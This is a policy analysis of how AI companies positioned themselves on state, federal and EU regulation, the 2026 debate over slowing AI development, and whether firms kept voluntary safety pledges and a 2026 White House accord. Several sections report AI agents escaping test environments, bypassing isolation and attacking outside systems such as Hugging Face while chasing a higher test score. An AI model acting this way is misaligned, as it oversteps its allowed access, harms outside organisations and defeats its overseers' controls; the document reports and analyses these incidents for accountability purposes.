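The technology associations opposed SB 1047, as did Google, Meta and OpenAI, but Anthropic and Musk did not. Some companies were also divided internally. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, supported the bill in a public letter.

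SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires much less. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it, while the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association lobbied against it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had already agreed to testing with the federal government or signed the EU's code. Google and Amazon, which support both associations, were much less active against the bill under their own names. This is consistent with Christina Toenshoff's argument that firms let associations take unpopular positions for them, but the two companies may also just not have cared much about the bill.

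OpenAI and Meta praised SB 53 after Newsom signed it. Their praise is weak evidence that they had wanted the bill, because, as David Broockman argued in the Medicare dispute, support that comes once a law is certain may be tactical. Anthropic's endorsement is better evidence because it came while the bill could still have failed.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the act and asked for a federal law. Leading the Future was already campaigning against Bores, the act's sponsor, partly because of the act. An official who looked only at OpenAI's statement would have thought that the company and its president's committee were on opposite sides.

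Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ultimately preferred a federal rule, but they disagreed about how strict it should be and whether states should wait for it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate later removed by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times, but he also wanted a national standard that would require developers to disclose how they test their models.

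In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and companies had to show their positions by signing or refusing. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, five of the Forum's six members, signed it, as did Mistral and Cohere. Meta, the sixth member, refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the first list of signatories included none of the leading Chinese developers.

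CCIA's European branch complained that the code placed too heavy a burden on developers, but two of its members, Amazon and Google, then signed it. CCIA may still have reported Google's view accurately, since Google also warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe. An official who inferred from CCIA's complaint that Google wouldn't sign would have been wrong, because a company can dislike a rule and still find it safer to comply.

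### The dispute over pace in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the disagreement moved from particular bills to how fast companies should develop AI. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the cloud company Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. He added, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

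Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The request was cautious, since a person could want the tools to exist and still oppose using them now.

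Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He did not ask companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, and proposed three steps:

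1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

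Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He was also frank about why a company might want its competitors to slow down at the same time, writing that coordination would let companies do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The companies now in the lead also have a reason unrelated to safety to like the plan, because slower development makes it harder for anyone to overtake them.

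OpenAI was already moving in the same direction. Three days before Amodei's essay, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported the company's argument that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given what is at stake. Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's call on the day he published it (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

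Altman wrote on 14 September that OpenAI did not need to wait "for an anti-trust exemption or legislation", according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*. OpenAI now wrote a safety case, a documented argument that a project is safe enough to proceed, before any training run it expected to "significantly increase capability", whereas earlier company policies had mostly dealt with releasing finished models. Altman also favoured shared industry standards for monitoring models and dealing with misaligned ones. Later that month he asked the UN Security Council for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

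The two companies still disagreed about the law. Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks and did not need one, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The two men probably had different activities in mind, since a joint slowdown carries more antitrust risk than shared safety tests. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. The Forum's members already share most of this, and the bill would not obviously cover a joint slowdown.

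Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown on 16 September. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he argued, so developers have a "strong natural incentive" to make them safe. He also pointed to legal liability (Kitson, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, 2026). He considered each company responsible for its own technology (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Ten days later he repeated his opposition but accepted that a company might pause over safety concerns (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

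Zuckerberg's market argument works better when a misaligned agent hurts the customer using it than when it hurts an outsider like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked without being asked to. Liability could help by making the developer pay for harm to outsiders. But Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have let California sue developers over catastrophic harm, so it would help to know what kind of liability Zuckerberg has in mind.

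Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed about the danger itself. He told Axios in July that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). In *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez compared Zuckerberg's position with Huang's statement that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". When Huang announced in September that artificial general intelligence had arrived, he promised 400,000 more of Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for training, so a slowdown could reduce its sales without giving it any of the advantage a leading developer would get.

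Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to who would be in charge under the leading companies' plan, which he called "a cartel by any other name" in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He compared the plan to credit ratings, where in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three agencies a special status without publishing how others could earn it. By his account, there were still only three such agencies 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities that nearly brought down the world economy.

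Gomez agreed that "AI needs guardrails", but disputed who should write them and whose interests they should protect. His objection about authorisation is a good one, because three companies can't consent to a rule on behalf of competitors who had no part in the decision. Cohere also has a commercial interest, since it sells models to banks and governments and would rather not let larger competitors decide what counts as safe. That interest doesn't make the rating agencies a bad comparison, but published entry criteria and seats for smaller developers would meet much of his objection without abandoning common standards.

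### Are the companies really so divided?

No coalition can honestly speak for all the frontier developers on the pace of AI development. Among the Forum's members, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported slowing down and Meta rejected it. Those two supporters make up a third of the membership, and support would rise to five-sixths if Amazon, Google and Microsoft all agreed with them. Meta could block the Forum from endorsing a slowdown if the decision had to be unanimous. A majority could endorse one without Meta, but the endorsement would not represent Meta, which trains frontier models.

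Meta matters more than its one seat suggests. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued in October that Meta's progress had ended hopes of a coordinated slowdown, because such efforts fail if one party doesn't comply. This is Mancur Olson's free-rider problem again. But Forlini's conclusion is too strong for steps that companies can take alone, such as Anthropic letting in evaluators or OpenAI writing safety cases.

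There is also good evidence that the companies agree on more than their quarrels suggest. All six Forum members have agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities, five of them signed the EU's code, and the four largest participants in the fight over state laws want a federal rule. Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement on pacing. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described the September calls for slower development as a rare moment of agreement among major AI labs, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

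Some of the public disagreement may be exaggerated. A company that sells itself as careful gains from criticising a reckless competitor, and one that wants the government's goodwill may attack regulation more loudly than it would in private. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" the same week Zuckerberg distanced himself from the slowdown. Public agreement can be tactical too, since a developer that expects regulation may want a reputation for having asked for it.

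Peter Swenson's method of looking at what a policy would cost each firm helps here. Sharing information about a flaw takes a developer little effort and may save it from an attack. A common federal law would spare all of them from following several state laws. But a slowdown would protect the leaders' position, hold back a company that is catching up, as Meta was, and reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Their public positions mostly follow these interests, so the division over pace is probably real and lasting. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it also supported SB 1047 and SB 53, which would have imposed costs on it directly.

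An official can therefore give a good deal of weight to a joint statement from the developers on how to test models or report incidents, if it names the companies behind it. On how fast to build AI, or who should pay when it causes harm, it is better to ask each company separately. Meta and Nvidia both signed the White House accord in the same month that Zuckerberg rejected coordination. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described the accord as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. The accord may reflect real common ground, or it may contain little that Meta and Nvidia had opposed.

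## Whether AI developers have kept their joint safety pledges

AI developers had been making joint safety promises for three years before the 2026 accord, so outsiders have had time to check the earlier ones. The two main pledges are the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments they made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither carries a penalty for breaking it. Most large American developers have done the parts anyone can see, such as publishing a document. Outsiders know much less about whether the companies protect their models from theft or would hold back a dangerous one.

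### What the companies promised

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Sixteen companies signed at Seoul, including Mistral from France, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China and xAI, and four more joined later. Ten companies eventually signed both pledges. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed neither.

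The Seoul text repeats most of the White House promises and adds two important ones. By the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, each company had to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess severe risks and what it would do about them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds the company itself had set.

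| Promise | Pledge | Deadline | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts attack models to find flaws | Both | None | Partly, if the company publishes the results |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | Both | None | Hardly, because the exchanges are confidential |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Both | None | Hardly |
| Reward people who report flaws | Both | None | Yes |
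| Help users recognise AI-made audio and images | Both | None | Yes, by testing the output |
| Report what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | Both | None | Yes, though a report may leave things out |
| Research risks to society and help with its greatest challenges | Both | None | Hardly, because almost any project would count |
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul | February 2025 | Yes |
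| Hold back a model that exceeds the company's risk thresholds | Seoul | None | Only if the thresholds are measurable and the test results are public |

The White House commitments also left unclear which models they covered. The July signatories' promises were limited to models more powerful than any already released, while the September signatories' promises covered any model more powerful than their own best one. If Meta had released a model in 2024 that beat its earlier models but trailed GPT-4, the September wording would have covered it, but the July wording, which Meta had signed, would not have. When the first companies signed, Fortune (2023) pointed out that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold companies accountable.

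### How companies scored on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, becomes three indicators: whether the company keeps weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

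A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and the whole team resolved the rest through discussion. Companies scored 53 per cent on average.

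| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Palantir | 47% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Scale AI | 40% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies did much better on some commitments than on others:

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks |
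|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-made audio and images | 92% | 14 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 1 |
| Sharing information | 53% | 2 |
| Attacking models to find flaws | 35% | 2 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 |
| Rewarding people who report flaws | 34% | 3 |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 1 |

The average in the last row depends on Palantir's score for protecting model weights, which is full marks in the paper's detailed results but zero in its summary. A zero would lower the average to 17 per cent and Palantir's own total to 37 per cent. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published no adequate evidence that they protected their weights.

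The top figure of 92 per cent is misleading because companies that made no audio or images got the points automatically. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent. The eight companies that did make audio or images averaged 84 per cent, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked highest, averaging 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. Membership earned points on two indicators about sharing information, but without them the gap would narrow only from about 34 percentage points to about 30. The Forum may have helped its members comply by publishing technical guidance. A simpler explanation is that its members are the companies whose main models the White House had in mind. Wang and colleagues doubt that a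 promise to guard model weights made much sense for companies that mostly don't develop models.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. A developer that guarded its model weights well but didn't disclose it would get no points, and it might have a good reason for secrecy, because details of security measures can help thieves. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

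The scores also don't measure how much the pledge changed the companies' behavior, because nobody scored them before they signed. OpenAI, for example, had published a long report on GPT-4's risks in March 2023, four months before it promised to publish such reports. Researchers had the same difficulty with England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, where companies often pledged to do what they were already doing.

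### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is much easier to check. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of the companies that agreed to it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* divides the 20 signatories as follows, with the details of xAI's timing added:

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
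| Published a draft by the deadline and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published something else | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 20 companies have therefore published a safety policy. METR (2025) counted the same twelve in March 2025, and its December update, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, added no others. Most companies that missed the deadline have still not published a policy, and they have faced no consequences.

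Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a joint pledge changed what AI developers do. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a framework before the Seoul summit, and several of the others released theirs in the last days before the Paris summit. Pledging a specific document by a fixed date seems to have been enough to get companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to write their first frameworks.

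A company could still publish a framework without including everything it had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the Seoul commitments, found nine days after the deadline that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully met the pledge. Its examples included Meta and xAI, which had published documents, and Mistral, which had not.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the two pledges. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and survey responses from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts each graded only the areas that fitted their expertise and decided how much weight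 to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | Published |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Published |
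| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | Published |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | Did not sign |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Published |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Signed, not published |

Mistral signed the Seoul pledge and finished last. Alibaba did not sign but did almost exactly as well as Z.ai, which did. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence of how carefully a company behaves. The reviewers gave signatories without a framework some credit for signing, though one reviewer thought signing was worth little.

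The grades are a poor measure of whether companies kept their promises. Some indicators concern things the companies never promised, such as limits on military use. Another is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, against building superintelligence. Small differences between grades also mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is so close to the boundary that it appears as a C+ in the Index's text and a C in its table. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

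The reviewers' comments on specific practices are more useful for judging the pledges. At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Two years later, the reviewers found that the published frameworks seldom had numerical thresholds and that Meta had not disclosed some of its thresholds. They also found that almost no company got a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, which is late if a model is dangerous before its release.

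### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat competitors on common benchmarks by meaningful margins, but it published no safety report that day. Google published a short document with a brief section on safety 22 days after the release, and a fuller one on 28 April, 34 days after the release. The fuller document reported that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, but not enough to reach Google's danger thresholds. It mentioned outside testers without naming them.

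In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter. The signatories objected to the delay and to Google's failure to disclose whether government testers had taken part, and they asked Google to set a timetable for future safety reports.

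In reply, Google told *Time* magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and others. It now named some of the outside testers, but acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after its release. Google had said in April that the March version was "experimental" and that it would publish a report with the full launch. But within days of the March release, it had given the model to all users of the free Gemini app. The parliamentarians argued that calling a public model experimental did not remove the duty to report on it.

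Google can defend itself on the wording. The Seoul text commits companies to report publicly on their models but sets no deadline, so a report published after 34 days still counts. Companies also promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk. A bare reference to "external testers" explains little, but it is hard to prove that it breaks the promise.

The complaint about the British institute fits a different promise better. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet given the institute the access they had agreed to.

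Google therefore probably did not violate the wording of the Seoul commitments on timing, but it defeated much of their purpose. People who wanted to judge the model's risks before relying on it had to wait over a month, and the public learned which testers had taken part only after five months and a public complaint.

### Rewriting a promise so that outsiders can check it

The dispute was hard to settle because the Seoul signatories promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and proper uses, without specifying when or in how much detail. A checkable version might read like this:

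*On or before the first day that anyone other than its staff and hired testers can use a new model, whatever the company calls the release, the company will publish a report that gives:*

- *each test it ran for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, with the date, the result and the threshold in its safety framework*
- *the name of each outside tester, when the tester had access, and whether it was free to publish its findings*
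- *any result the company is withholding, the reason, and the government body that has received it*

Under this strict version, Google would have broken its promise on 25 March 2025, regardless of what "experimental" means. A company that complied could prove it by pointing to a dated page. Careful companies have a reason to prefer this version, because the vague one gives them no way to show they complied.

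Better wording can't solve every problem. A company could keep a precise promise by running weak tests and reporting them on time. It could also lie, and an outsider would need access to the model or the company's records to find out. Some companies might refuse to sign anything so specific. Wang and colleagues still recommend precise commitments, along with promises tailored to each type of company and regular public reports on what each company has done. They point to a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken on each, though a company's own list does not prove that the actions were sufficient.

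### Companies that rewrote their frameworks

The Seoul pledge let companies change their approach as long as they published the change and their reasons, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a database entry on the agreement. This flexibility is sensible because the science of testing AI is young and a fixed procedure might soon be useless. But it also lets a company weaken its framework without clearly breaking the pledge.

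Several AI developers have kept their joint safety pledges. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, provided for putting a model on hold or taking other precautions if it neared a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company added that its use of the new protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that one company's precautions do much less good when others take none.

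In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Anthropic had gone furthest in promising to stop alone, so it drew the most criticism when it changed that promise. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with a promise to consider delaying, depending partly on what competitors were doing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The new version also added regular risk reports and outside reviews of some of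 them, and the Index's reviewers gave Anthropic credit for these additions.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta has weakened its promise to pause too. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the findings suggest that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

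The companies' reason is a serious one, because a careful developer that stops alone also loses income and influence. But this was a reason to make a joint pledge. All the signatories promised at Seoul to hold back a model that was too dangerous, so that none would have to do it alone. If each company's restraint depends on its competitors', a single careless developer, even one that never signed, can free all of them from their promises. For example, a risky release by DeepSeek, which promised nothing, could lead OpenAI to reconsider its safeguards.

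Whether any of these changes broke the Seoul promise depends on what a threshold means. A company may argue that its model stays below the threshold because an equally dangerous one is already available, so its own adds little risk. Because each company sets its own thresholds, an outsider can't easily show that a company has moved one to suit itself. The best evidence would come from comparing the company's framework before and after a difficult release, which requires someone to keep the old versions.

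Frameworks have become stronger in other ways. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the risks of internal use, and Meta has promised to publish a description of how it intends its models to behave. After the Index stopped collecting evidence in June, Anthropic promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI began writing safety cases before major training runs. These promises are about checking models, whereas the ones that have weakened are mostly about stopping, which costs a company far more.

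### Accidents and broken promises

Companies promised to test their models, guard them and report on them, not that the models would never do harm. A company can keep these promises and still have an accident. OpenAI had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study, yet its agents attacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs in 2026. Apple had the lowest score but has had no comparable incident, most likely because it does not build agents that could cause one.

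An accident is evidence of a broken promise only if an investigation finds that the company skipped something it had promised to do. To judge OpenAI, an investigator would ask whether it had tested the agents' ability to attack other computers, what the tests showed, and whether anyone acted on the results. If OpenAI skipped a test it had promised to run, it should be penalized. If the tests were thorough and still missed the problem, OpenAI kept its promise, but the promise was inadequate and the tests need to be improved.

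A company can also cause serious harm without breaking either pledge. The Index's reviewers gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, citing reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors. But xAI never signed the White House commitments, which mention protecting children, and the framework it promised at Seoul concerns severe risks such as large-scale attacks. An official judging a company's safety needs to check both its incidents and whether it kept its promises.

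### Promises that have become law

California and the European Union have since made several of these promises compulsory. The main requirements of California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased model weights. No later than the day it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

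That would have settled most, but possibly not all, of the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law does not count sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, so a company could again describe an early release as experimental. But it would have trouble persuading a court that it had offered a model to millions of people in a free app mainly to evaluate it.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Protecting model weights, the promise with the lowest score in Wang and colleagues' study, is now a legal duty in both places. Outsiders may not learn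 more about how companies protect weights under the EU's rules, because companies send the detailed reports to the Commission and need not publish them in full.

Neither law requires a developer to stop at a particular level of danger. California holds each company to the framework it wrote, and a company that makes an important change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. California can therefore enforce a promise to pause only while it remains in the company's framework. By the time California's law took effect, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made their promises to pause depend on what competitors do, and Anthropic did the same the following month.

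## An assessment of the 2026 White House accord and the planned standards authority

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House promising to have outsiders audit their AI safety controls. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a private organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to set common rules for testing models and reporting accidents. The Authority would do more than the accord but cover fewer companies. So far, neither includes a way to penalise a company that breaks its commitments.

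### What the six companies promised

The document's formal title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term President Trump now uses for artificial intelligence. He signed it along with the heads of five of the companies and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits that each company agreed to put in place:

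1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
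4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law, and said they would carry them out either way.

The outside audit is potentially the most useful of the four, but a company could pass it without being safe. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what each control is intended to do. If a company designs a control to catch 80 per cent of its agents' attempts to leave a test environment, and it does, the control passes even though one attempt in five succeeds. The audits of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar weakness.

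None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. If only directors read the report, outsiders are not much more likely to discover a broken promise. Private inspections can still work, as they probably have at American nuclear plants, but there the insurer and rival chief executives see each plant's grade.

The accord also leaves open who can be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define what qualifications auditors need, how independent they must be, or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave its riskiest systems out of the audit. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from a rule requiring accredited auditors. Her criticism is still correct, and two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

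Much of the rest is not new, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, because the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. This makes the accord easier to keep but limits what it can change, as with the English health pledges that companies met by continuing what they were doing. The audit is probably the most demanding part, because the AI Safety Index's reviewers had found by June that almost no company got a truly independent review of its safety tests.

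### The incidents that preceded the accord

The promise about unintended hacking followed incidents at the companies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had also reached beyond their test environments. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's model bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

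On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. If that is accurate, an internal safety team is not enough, because executives can ignore it. The board committee is supposed to prevent this, but it can do so only if the team can reach the directors without going through those executives.

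The companies also had a shared reputation to protect. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slower development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Responsible Care calmed investors without reducing members' pollution, so improved public opinion would be poor evidence that the accord is working.

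### Who wrote the accord

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly had the idea for the accord and circulated a draft. Gold (2026) first reported this in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, citing an unnamed source. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, the idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Two more sources confirmed Gold's account, and five people told Politico much the same. Two of those five said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. The story relies entirely on unnamed sources, but it is fairly credible because two news organisations reported it after speaking to several people.

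The accord's wording also fits this explanation. The signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Zuckerberg had argued two weeks earlier when he rejected a coordinated slowdown. The accord doesn't limit the pace of development, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for such a limit. Signing was voluntary, so any of the six companies could have refused a stricter text. As in the earlier example of five firms, when every company has a veto, the least willing one can set the position. The accord is therefore good evidence of the minimum that all six companies would accept, but not of what each of them wants.

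Zuckerberg's role could also make Meta more likely to comply. He had opposed acting with competitors, but his company has now publicly promised an outside audit that he reportedly proposed. It would be embarrassing for Meta to be the first to break that promise.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed on the accord, but neither company signed. Not signing doesn't mean they are less careful. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) reports that Microsoft already has a committee of senior executives that writes its AI rules, an office that enforces them and a board committee that oversees the system. Its review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. In December, Microsoft also joined a different pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting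 in Scotland with King Charles III. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI among the other signatories.

### The deadlines set in December

For two months the accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The White House then published these commitments, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

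| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and aim to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance |

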